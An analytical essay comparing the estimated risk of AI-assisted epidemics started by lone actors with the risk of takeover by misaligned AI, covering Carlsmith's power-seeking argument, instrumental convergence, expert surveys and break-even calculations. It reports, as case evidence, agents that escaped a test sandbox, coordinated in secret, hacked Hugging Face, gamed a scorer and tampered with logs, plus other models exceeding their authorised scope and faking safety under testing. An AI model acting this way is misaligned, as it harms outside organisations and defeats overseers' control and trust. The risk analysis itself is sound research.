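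The probability of an epidemic is proportional to willingness. If the rates for all three groups were thirty times lower, the annual probability in the AI scenario would fall from 1.0 per cent to less than 0.04 per cent, which is below the bottom of Righetti's published range. The reviewers did not push him toward lower rates. The median superforecaster's range for graduates was about three times higher than his, though again given after reading the draft.

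We cannot use history to determine where in Righetti's starting range the true probability lies. At the bottom of the range, 0.02 per cent a year, the chance of thirty years without an epidemic of this kind would be 99 per cent. At the top, 1.4 per cent a year, it would still be 66 per cent. Waiting would not help much either, because even at 1 per cent a year the chance of a decade without one is 90 per cent. AI's effect on laboratory work is also difficult to measure. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) noted that variable biological data and tacit knowledge make it hard to set a credible baseline.

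### Attackers who adapt, and earlier forecasts

Engineers developed this kind of calculation for systems such as power stations, where a part fails at a fairly steady rate. Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox, whom Righetti cites, argued in 2011 that the method can mislead when analysts apply it to terrorism, because terrorists look for weak points and change their plans. In 2008 a committee of the US National Academies had already advised the Department of Homeland Security not to base decisions on its far more elaborate model of bioterrorism until it had corrected the model's flaws.

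Attackers' ability to adapt could raise or lower Righetti's result. An attacker who meets an obstacle may find a way around it, so assuming a fixed success rate would exaggerate the effect of a new defence. Another may decide that a gun or a bomb is easier and never attempt an attack with a virus. The only response to better tools that Righetti explicitly includes is a doubling of willingness, and he chose that factor by judgement.

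Similar models have also given very different answers to the same question. In 2006 Matthew Bunn of Harvard University put illustrative numbers into a model of nuclear terrorism and got a 29 per cent chance of an attack within ten years. The political scientist John Mueller listed 20 obstacles that a terrorist group would have to overcome, and calculated that even with a 50 per cent chance at each one, the group would succeed less than once in a million attempts (0.5²⁰). The result depends heavily on how many obstacles an analyst lists, and on whether a group that overcomes one becomes more likely to overcome the next.

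Asking experts for a direct forecast avoids that problem but has its own. A 2005 survey of specialists by the office of Senator Richard Lugar estimated a 50 per cent chance of an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five years. No biological or nuclear attack with mass casualties followed, but insurgents in Iraq used chlorine in bombs in 2007, so whether the forecast failed depends partly on what counts as an attack. An event with a 50 per cent chance also fails to happen half the time. The survey is a reason to distrust alarming expert forecasts, but one result cannot show how much to correct them.

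### The case for a simple model

People who call the risk "serious" or "speculative" are also making an estimate, but nobody can check it. Righetti's reviewers could see which of his numbers they disagreed with and replace them, and anyone can do the same in an online version. Readers can see the problem with the presidential plots only because he published his calculations. He notes that much of the literature on terrorism risk recommends keeping such models simple and pairing them with a written account of the threat, because attacks are too rare for anyone to rely on the numbers alone.

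Analysts can also use a model like this to find where better evidence would help. The number of people who want to start an epidemic matters at least as much as what novices can do, but analysts would learn little about it from another laboratory trial. Intelligence agencies may know of plots that never became public, so they are better placed than AI companies to narrow the estimate.

Even so, the output is more useful for comparing assumptions than as a forecast. The claim that AI would raise the risk severalfold if it passed the thresholds is more reliable than the 1.0 per cent figure, because an error in the overall level of willingness changes both scenarios by the same factor, so it cancels out of the ratio. Without the assumed doubling of willingness, the central values still give a fourfold rise.

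### What the model leaves out

Righetti's model leaves out state programmes and organised groups with more than five members working on a weapon, such as an equivalent of Aum Shinrikyo. This is partly because AI would add less to what they can already do. They would still contribute to the total risk of misuse, and a well-funded group might turn a small amount of help into a working weapon more reliably than a lone novice could.

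The model also omits attacks with agents that do not spread from person to person, such as anthrax and ricin. By one count that Righetti cites, biological terrorism killed nine people between 1970 and 2019. He calculates that attacks with non-contagious agents would have to happen more than ten times a year, killing over 100 people each time, to reach 1,000 expected deaths a year. Military-scale anthrax attacks are the exception, since a 1993 US government study estimated that one on Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people. However, Righetti thinks only a group with considerable resources could carry one out.

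He also leaves out chemical weapons and laboratory accidents. For these reasons, he suggests treating his figures as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI at a given level of ability. They are a lower bound only if his rates of willingness are not too high and no one has yet acted to reduce the risk. In the AI scenario, he assumes no new safeguards on the models, no stricter checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA, and no improvement in the response to outbreaks.

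## Estimating the risk from misaligned AI

Righetti could count biologists and past epidemics, and he could draw on a few real plots even when guessing about motive. Analysts of misaligned AI have no past catastrophe to start from, and the systems most capable of a takeover probably do not exist yet.

Righetti can add up millions of tiny individual risks because people mostly decide separately whether to attack. The same method would not work for AI systems, because copies of a model share any flaw that training left in it. Ten thousand copies may behave well for years and then fail in the same week. Adding up their risks as if they were independent would overestimate the chance of at least one failure and underestimate the chance of thousands at once.

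In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) points out that the term "threat modelling" implies a threat actor, but some risks from AI have no clear one. Chin instead maps the steps that lead from a hazard to a harm. Analysts who want to quantify the risk do much the same, then assign a probability to each step.

### Six premises about power-seeking

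The best-known estimate of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. Carlsmith considers systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand fairly accurately what they would gain from having power over people. He calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

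His argument has six premises, all about what happens by 2070. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building ones that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
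| Some deployed systems do seek power this way, causing over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5 per cent. It covers roughly half a century, so it cannot be set directly beside Righetti's annual probabilities.

Carlsmith gives the third premise only 40 per cent because he thinks developers need a system to behave well only in the situations it will actually meet. He expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in any situation. Developers can also limit a system's abilities and monitor what it does, and he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release. A system could pass those tests by pretending to be safe, but he regards this as a fairly specific behaviour that developers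 will be looking for. However, competition may lead some companies to deploy a system they have doubts about.

For the fourth and fifth premises, he relies on people noticing smaller failures first. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the companies involved would have strong reasons to avoid losses on that scale. As precedents for correction, he notes that nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors and that most countries have avoided human cloning. Correction could fail if AI abilities advance too quickly, or if systems that have learned to behave well wait to act until people can no longer stop them.

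Carlsmith warns readers not to rely on the exact figures. His central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood, and when he used low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10 per cent, but he gave no new figures for the individual premises.

The estimate should rise somewhat simply because time has passed. The first two premises concern whether anyone will build such systems. Someone who considered both settled by 2026, and kept the other four unchanged, would get 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 9.9 per cent. The estimate would nearly double without that person learning anything about whether alignment is hard.

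### Does a long chain understate the risk?

A chain of premises can produce a low estimate for reasons unrelated to AI. People are reluctant to give very high probabilities, and the effect compounds with each premise. Someone who never goes above 80 per cent cannot reach more than 26 per cent with six premises (0.8⁶), but could reach 51 per cent with three. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. The fifth premise is about a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage and nobody has fixed the problem. A reader who has today's world in mind will probably give it too low a probability.

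Carlsmith raises both problems himself, and adds that the conclusion could be true even if a premise were false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again came to about 5 per cent. He admits this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in six steps. When superforecasters reviewed his report in 2023, their combined answers to the six premises multiplied to about 0.2 per cent, but they put the probability of the whole argument at 1 per cent.

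Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, gave the same three premises probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 per cent. Their product is 77 per cent, which he thought was still too low, partly because of this problem with chains. Both men used the same three premises, so the number of steps cannot explain why his answer is about seventeen times Carlsmith's. Soares expects that an AI capable of long, deep reasoning could gain an overwhelming advantage and kill everyone suddenly, before anyone could learn from smaller failures. His hope rested mostly on the possibility that such systems would arrive later than he expected.

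A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that its 5 per cent estimate implies 95 per cent confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which the commenter thought was far too confident. Carlsmith replied that leaving a claim whole can hide how many separate things have to happen for it to be true. They disagree partly about the starting point. Being 95 per cent confident needs strong support if disaster will happen unless people solve a difficult problem, but a 5 per cent estimate may be too high if disaster requires six unusual things to happen in turn.

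### Is each premise too speculative?

Other critics object to what goes into the chain. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) find most accounts of loss of control vague. They say these accounts compound conditional probabilities without an evidence-based model, and show that a catastrophe is conceivable but do not explain how a system would turn a bad objective into large-scale damage. They do not dismiss the danger, but argue that autonomous cyber weapons built by states are a more concrete route to it and would not require superhuman intelligence.

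Carlsmith has similar doubts. He says his scenario seems like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are generally wrong. He also says that the people he talks to most about the subject are heavily selected for being worried about it.

Both objections can be right, because multiplying the probabilities may make the estimate too low, and the probabilities themselves have little evidence behind them. None of Carlsmith's six probabilities is based on an observed frequency, as some of Righetti's inputs are. Carlsmith's figures are most useful for showing where people disagree. His disagreement with Soares is largely about the second and third steps of the short version, and whether AI systems would seek power at all is central to both steps.

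### Why an AI might seek power

The usual argument is that power helps with almost any aim, an idea known as *instrumental convergence*. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed it in papers between 2008 and 2012. An AI with the goal of proving theorems and one with the goal of selling shoes would both do better with more computers, more money and nobody able to switch them off, without needing to hate people or value power for its own sake.

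Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in 2021. Suppose, for example, that an agent can accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which leaves it a choice of nine others. If its favourite among the ten outcomes is random, the agent will need to stay on to reach it nine times out of ten. So for most goals, the agent does better by keeping its options open, even though nobody designed it to resist being switched off. However, training does not pick goals at random, and staying switched on falls far short of taking over the world.

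The philosopher David Thorstad has attacked the second gap in detail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents will therefore pursue power.
- They will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity will permanently lose control.

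Thorstad accepts the first, but the argument for takeover needs the third. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI with several goals might hold back in the same way. Showing that an AI is misaligned is not enough, since one that valued green tea slightly too highly would also be misaligned. The AI would have to care so little about human disempowerment, or so much about another goal, that it would accept human disempowerment to achieve that goal.

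Thorstad thinks the usual examples of misaligned training fall short of this. One agent, rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. These were very simple systems. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

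Thorstad is right that the step from wanting some power to wanting all of it needs its own argument. His GPT-4o example is less persuasive, because it shows only that a model can give the right answer in a conversation. A model working for days on a difficult task may act differently, as some did in 2026.

### Two further objections and the replies

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung defend the argument against two objections. The first, which they take from a 2024 paper by Sharadin, is that seeking extreme power may not be the best way for an agent to achieve its goal. Moderate power might serve the goal nearly as well as total power, and a specialised method might serve it better than either. Trying to overpower humanity also has drawbacks.

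Suppose an AI has one piece of work to finish and, to use invented numbers, a 90 per cent chance of finishing it by ordinary means. A successful takeover would raise that chance to 99 per cent, and a failed one would leave the work unfinished. An attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 0.90 ÷ 0.99, or about 91 per cent. But if the AI's goal is to finish as much work as possible, and it could do a thousand times as much after a takeover, an attempt is worthwhile at any chance of success above 0.1 per cent.

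Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung rely partly on the second kind of case. They expect developers to have strong incentives to build AIs with open-ended goals, which have no limits in time or space. They add that a takeover would require little effort from an AI sufficiently superior to humans. An AI that found a better method might also still seek power, just as people who drink enough water to stay alive still see a doctor. If it can do many things at once, it could do its work directly and gather power in the background.

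These replies are good if the AI is vastly more capable than people, as the authors assume. They are weaker for earlier, less capable systems, which could easily fail and lose everything. Most commercial tasks also have an end, so the reply about open-ended goals depends on whether companies choose to build AIs with such goals or training produces them by accident.

The second objection is that an AI might have no single goal to maximise. Some kinds of training reward actions that worked before, without giving the system any overall aim. The system could end up with competing rules of thumb, each active only in certain situations, somewhat like human habits. Such a system might never pursue power, or anything else, without limit.

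Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that such a system could still learn to plan, because planning is useful for so many tasks that training would favour it. Once it can plan, it can notice that power would help. Even without planning, it could learn heuristics for gaining access or resources, because training preserves heuristics that work and these often do. They also suggest that many humans would plausibly take control of humanity if they could do so securely, even though humans are not perfect maximisers. Thorstad claims that most people find world domination unappealing, but neither side offers data.

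The reply establishes that messy motives do not make an AI safe, but not that they lead to takeover, because a competing heuristic, such as a trained reluctance to cause harm, could also stop a dangerous plan. Whether it would do so depends on the particular system, and experience from 2026 provides some evidence.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of difficult hacking exercises, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. They escaped the test environment, broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, and then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this activity to an unreleased model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol.

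OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents that communicated through an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a hierarchy in which one agent assigned jobs to others. The agent that created the board passed its work to a successor when its computing budget ran low.

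Early accounts of the agents' motive were simple. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face thought the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and described its behaviour as fairly cautious.

According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on any exercise. They then spent days trying to make the automated scorer accept the cheating, and even tried to tamper with logs. METR (2026) concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* pointed out that the public version of the test penalises answers obtained by the wrong route. The agents had apparently assumed that OpenAI's version did too. The report also estimated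 that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs could not be broken in the intended way, which left many agents with no legitimate solution.

Nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack, and the company stopped it when it understood what was happening. The attack therefore counts as misalignment under the tests used earlier for sorting scenarios, and OpenAI called the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". It also resembles instrumental convergence on a small scale, because access to other people's computers was a means to the agents' goal of a passing score. That goal was limited and had nothing to do with power, which counts against the hope that only open-ended goals are dangerous.

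The agents' behaviour is also relevant to Thorstad's example of a model that gave the right moral answer. One agent noticed that another was attacking Hugging Face, called this malicious and stayed out of it. A second vetoed a plan to deceive people into helping, though it had taken part in the attack. Some agents could therefore recognise wrongdoing, but hundreds joined in, either because they did not recognise it or despite doing so. Competing motives restrained a few agents but did not restrain the group as a whole.

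The attack is much weaker evidence about takeover. The investigators found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to evade detection by humans. Nothing they reported suggests that the agents wanted lasting control of anything or resisted being shut down. OpenAI deactivated the main model and locked it away. The damage was far less than a trillion dollars. The agents were also told to hack as part of the tests, which is unusual, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* maintains that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe.

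The investigation had limits that make both conclusions less certain. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July, although agents had broken out of their environments before then. The researchers could not question the model responsible for most of the activity. They had only six days at OpenAI, so they relied on AI to read the transcripts. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident. In one case, the AI reviewer did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. A hidden motive would be hard to find under these conditions, so the lack of evidence for one is only mildly reassuring.

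### Breaches, simulations and a cancelled release

Models from companies other than OpenAI have also exceeded their authority. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. The company had set up the tests incorrectly, so human error was part of the cause. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The problem therefore does not seem to come from one company's training methods.

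These incidents show what agents can do, but not how often they do it. The UK AI Security Institute's simulations are more useful for estimating frequency. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model was more capable but not more restrained. The rate applies only to these scenarios and is weak evidence of how a model would behave when doing office work with its safeguards on.

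Later that month, Reuters cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is further evidence that the behaviour persists in newer models. It is also an example of a company finding a problem through testing and holding a model back, as Carlsmith hoped companies would.

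### How far the incidents should move the estimate

The incidents bear most directly on Carlsmith's third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than attractive but dangerous ones. How much they should change someone's estimate depends on how surprising they would be if the premise were false. Suppose someone starts at Carlsmith's 40 per cent and thinks an incident like July's had a 90 per cent chance of happening by now if the premise is true. Apart from Carlsmith's 40 per cent, the numbers here are invented.

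- If the chance was 60 per cent even with the premise false, the 40 per cent rises to (0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6), or 50 per cent. The whole chain goes from 5.1 to 6.4 per cent.
- If the chance was only 10 per cent with the premise false, the 40 per cent rises to 86 per cent, and the whole chain to 11 per cent.

Such an incident seems to have been fairly likely either way, since companies were giving capable agents hacking tests with weakened safeguards and, in some cases, no legitimate solution. But few people would have predicted that 700 agents would join a coordinated attack and that hardly any would refuse. An increase between the two calculations seems reasonable, and neither comes close to Soares's 77 per cent.

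The later premises depend on whether people correct small failures before large ones occur. The record on this is mixed. CyberScoop (2026) reports that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May, more than two months earlier. OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After the attack, OpenAI planned tighter network controls, more monitoring of what its models write as they reason, and changes to training. Carlsmith's scenario becomes more likely if companies respond only after outsiders have been harmed, because a sufficiently capable system might not leave them time to respond.

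Developers' own judgements are mixed. OpenAI concluded that the July attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security, which is a more serious admission than blaming a badly secured test. According to Help Net Security's account of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November, the model made fewer attempts to break out of test environments. But the newest Claude models also suspect more often that they are being tested, so that improvement may not carry over to real work. Company ratings are therefore weakest as evidence against deliberate deception, the possibility that matters most for takeover.

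METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst of them, preferably with independent researchers, to learn what motives drove the behaviour and how training produced them. If investigators found that agents had learned only to chase test scores, and that the behaviour stopped once developers removed impossible tasks, that would favour a lower estimate for the third premise. If agents trained on ordinary work also began to collect access they had no immediate use for, the case for expecting a takeover would be considerably stronger than it is now.

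## How experts rank the two risks

Righetti and Carlsmith used different methods, so a gap between their estimates may reflect the methods as much as the risks. Asking one panel about both risks on one scale avoids that problem, and Saeri and colleagues did roughly this in a June 2026 study. Their experts ranked catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks slightly above catastrophe from misaligned AI over five years. AI ranks first in older estimates, which cover a century and count only far larger disasters.

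### The Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing how others answered and why. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 participants completed all of them.

For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the period to late 2030. They did this once assuming that nobody would add new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and companies would take "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones. The researchers deliberately kept that description short, so participants may have had quite different policies in mind. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

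| Category | Experts in the field | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% |

The 17 per cent figure for misalignment comes from adding back the 8 points that participants thought pragmatic measures would remove. It is only four points below the weapons figure. If the misalignment average is about as uncertain as the dangerous capabilities average, which had a similar number of raters, its interval would run from roughly 12 to 22 per cent and overlap most of the weapons interval.

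The study also doesn't show which risk would be easier to reduce. Participants expected pragmatic measures to remove a little over 40% of the weapons risk and a little under 50% of the misalignment risk. Saeri and colleagues add that a risk may fall by a large amount only because it started high.

### What the categories cover

Axios reported the two 12 per cent figures in an article about AI and engineered pathogens, and noted that help with biological weapons falls within the top-ranked category. That weapons category also covers any other deliberate use of AI to develop or use weapons, including malware, autonomous weapons and nuclear arms, by governments as well as lone attackers.

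The "dangerous capabilities" category covers systems with abilities such as deception, weapons design or hacking, whether the harm comes from a malicious person, a misaligned system or a malfunction. It therefore includes both misuse and misalignment. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI helping to make a biological weapon could belong in both this category and the weapons one. Adding 21.5 to 21.0 would therefore count some disasters twice, and it would be a mistake to attribute all of the 21.5 to either misuse or misalignment.

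Losses of 100 billion dollars also count as a catastrophe in this survey, even if nobody dies. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told participants to use the highest severity level that applied if a risk could cause several types of harm. Two participants commented on harms other than a small group using a virus. One wrote that cyberattacks already do more economic damage each year than the catastrophic level requires, but put that level at 20 billion dollars, a fifth of the figure in the published scale. The other, commenting on dangerous capabilities, pointed to casualties from AI-enhanced drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

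Even in the scenario with more capable AI in Righetti's model, the chance that a lone actor causes an epidemic with a million deaths is about 0.5 per cent a year, or 2.5 per cent over five years. That is about an eighth of the participants' 21 per cent for weapons. The participants may have been more pessimistic than Righetti, but much of their figure probably concerns states, malware and money.

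The misalignment category is also broader than takeover. One participant's example was a coding agent deleting part of a company's database, which would cause mayhem if the records belonged to an aviation authority. Another expected moderate economic and social damage from many narrow systems, rather than a single superintelligence that either behaves or destroys everything. Others doubted that AI systems have goals of their own. The 17 per cent figure therefore doesn't give the probability of a takeover by 2030.

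### Who answered

Participants estimated probabilities only for risks in which they claimed expertise. The 84 people who rated weapons and the 125 who rated misalignment are overlapping but different groups, so part of the four-point difference may come from who was in each. People also tend to specialise in dangers they already find alarming. The researchers have published their data, so an analyst could check the order among only those who rated both risks.

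Every participant was asked which three risks most concerned them over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen most often, by 26.8 per cent. Dangerous capabilities came joint fourth with 21.6 per cent, and misalignment was not in the top five. These answers are better evidence of how experts rank the risks than the probability estimates are, because the same people considered every risk. But the question used the same broad categories, and people can be concerned about a risk without thinking it likely.

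The panel included few people who investigate attackers for a living. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, lists corporate risk managers, AI safety specialists, academics and AI policymakers, but does not mention counter-terrorism officers or biosecurity specialists. Only 12 participants said they worked for a government, and nine worked for leading AI companies. The study therefore adds little to what practitioners know about how many people want to carry out a mass-casualty attack.

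Axios reports a much stronger consensus among the heads of AI companies and other leading figures in the field. Its journalists ask them in private which AI risk worries them most, and say that almost all name a killer pathogen. The article does not give the number of people asked or attribute any answer to a named person. The question also does not specify how soon the disaster would happen or how bad it would be, and Axios calls the scenario plausible but not likely. A company head may find it easier to name a danger from strangers than one from the company's own product. The answers are a reason to take biological misuse seriously, but weak evidence that it is a larger risk than misalignment.

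### Why the probabilities may be too high

Saeri and colleagues report means, not medians. Suppose, with invented numbers, that eight experts put a risk at 5 per cent and two put it at 85 per cent. The mean is 21 per cent, although most of the experts said 5. A few high estimates may have raised the reported means in a similar way, because participants disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, and misalignment and dangerous capabilities were among the more disputed risks.

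The results for less dramatic risks are another reason for doubt. Even with pragmatic measures, participants gave all 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030, including exposure to toxic content and AI that works less well for some groups of people. Some participants may have expected the damage from these to add up to the breakdown of society. It seems at least as likely that people dividing 100 points among five boxes put a few in the last one, catastrophe, out of habit. That would inflate every figure and make the differences between risks look smaller than they are.

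The researchers note that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. They consider their results broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". With that margin, the true value for a figure of 21 per cent could be as low as about 2 per cent.

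The answers are also a year old. The last round closed before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic disclosed its five cases of biological research. Those events gave people new reasons to worry about both risks, so it is hard to guess whether the ranking would be different now.

### Longer horizons and larger disasters

The best-known forecasts for this century come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, some of whom specialized in AI or biosecurity. Participants forecast alone, then in teams, and could earn prizes for arguments that persuaded others. Hardly anyone changed their mind about the largest risks. In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Karger and colleagues defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of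 humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about one in ten from misaligned AI and one in thirty from engineered pandemics. He warned that his figures could easily be wrong by a factor of three, and an error of that size in either one could make the two risks equal.

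| Source | Period | Threshold | Weapons or pathogens | Misalignment or AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, no new measures | To 2030 | A million deaths, 100 billion dollars or similar | 21% | about 17% |
| Tournament, experts | To 2100 | A tenth of humanity | 3% | 12% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | To 2100 | A tenth of humanity | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Tournament, experts | To 2100 | Extinction | 1% | 3% |
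| Tournament, superforecasters | To 2100 | Extinction | 0.01% | 0.38% |
| Ord | 100 years | Existential catastrophe | 3% | 10% |

The last two columns measure slightly different things from row to row. The tournament's pathogen figures include state attacks and pathogens that people could engineer without AI, and its AI figures do not separate misalignment from other AI risks. Specialists in each field gave its expert figures, so the 12 per cent and the 3 per cent come mostly from different people.

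Raising the threshold to extinction widened the gap between AI and engineered pathogens for the superforecasters but narrowed it for the experts. The superforecasters rated AI a little under three times as likely as engineered pathogens to kill a tenth of humanity, and 38 times as likely to cause extinction. For the experts, the ratio fell from four to three. These ratios of medians are only a rough guide, but they suggest where the groups disagreed. The superforecasters thought a pandemic that killed 800 million people would almost never go on to kill everyone, whereas the biosecurity specialists thought it might about one time in three.

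The period a survey covers also matters. The tournament's AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35 per cent, about a thirty-fifth of their figure for 2100. The superforecasters put it at 0.01 per cent, an even smaller share of their own figure for 2100. If they are right about the timing, a survey that asks only about the next five years would miss nearly all the risk from AI.

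A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this could reverse a ranking. Suppose that attacks have a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, while misaligned AI has a 0.02 per cent chance a year for the first five years and a 0.4 per cent chance a year after that. Adding up the yearly probabilities slightly overstates the totals.

- over 5 years: 1.0 per cent for attacks and 0.1 per cent for misaligned AI
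- over 75 years: 15 per cent for attacks and about 28 per cent for misaligned AI

So two people could agree on every yearly probability and still rank the risks differently if they consider different periods. But we can't attribute the Delphi study's different result to the period alone, because the surveys also used different thresholds, categories and participants, and three years of AI progress separated them. The Delphi study's misalignment figure for 2030 is almost fifty times the tournament experts' figure for AI, which is too large a gap to attribute confidently to any one of these differences.

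Experts and superforecasters in the tournament differed much more in the probabilities they gave than in how they ranked the risks. Experts' probability of extinction was about eight times as high as superforecasters' for AI, and a hundred times as high for engineered pathogens. The experts' figure for extinction from AI this century was roughly 3 per cent, which Saeri and colleagues cite as the tournament's figure, but superforecasters, who made up more than half of the participants, gave 0.38 per cent.

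Neither group clearly deserves more trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a year or two, and they did not foresee how fast AI would improve. In 2022 they gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6 per cent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results in July 2025. The experts were closer on that question, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups did about equally well across the tournament's short-term questions. Accuracy on those questions also had no clear connection with how high people put the risk of extinction.

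Few surveys separate the causes of an AI catastrophe. The forum post *Compiling resources comparing AI misuse, misalignment, and incompetence risk and tractability* describes a search for such surveys that found one survey of experts. That survey's misuse category excluded war, and its respondents disagreed widely. Neither the public results nor a longer private account explained their reasons. The 2025 survey by Williams and colleagues covers only misuse.

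The Delphi study improves on these because its participants rated misuse and misalignment separately and gave reasons, which show that some of them were thinking of cybercrime. A more useful survey would ask the same people about attacks by small groups and about takeover by misaligned AI. It would set thresholds in deaths alone, at a million and at a billion, and ask about both 2030 and 2100. That makes eight questions, few enough to put to counter-terrorism officers as well as AI researchers.

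## Comparing the two risks on one scale

The same estimates can rank either risk higher, depending on whether an analyst compares expected deaths or the expected number of disasters. Expected deaths weight each disaster by its size, while a count of disasters treats an epidemic that kills two million people and a takeover that kills everyone as one event each.

### The break-even calculation

Righetti's main estimate for more capable AI without new safeguards is 14,000 expected deaths a year from epidemics started by lone actors. A takeover that killed all eight billion people alive would account for the same number of expected deaths if its yearly probability were 14,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000, or about 1 in 570,000.

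An analyst who counts disasters compares their probabilities directly. Righetti gives these epidemics a chance of about 1 per cent a year, so a takeover would have to be equally likely to match them. That is 6,000 times the first break-even point, because his headline figures imply about 1.3 million deaths per epidemic and a takeover would kill 6,000 times as many people.

The table repeats the sum with the upper ends of his 90 per cent ranges. It also includes two rough adjustments: one converts his median death toll to a mean, and the other counts only epidemics that kill more than a million people.

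| What the analyst counts | Lone-actor epidemics, per year | Matching yearly chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths, headline | 14,000 | 1 in 570,000 |
| Expected deaths, rough mean | 60,000 | 1 in 130,000 |
| Expected deaths, upper estimate | 305,000 | 1 in 26,000 |
| Epidemics above 10,000 deaths | 1% | 1 in 100 |
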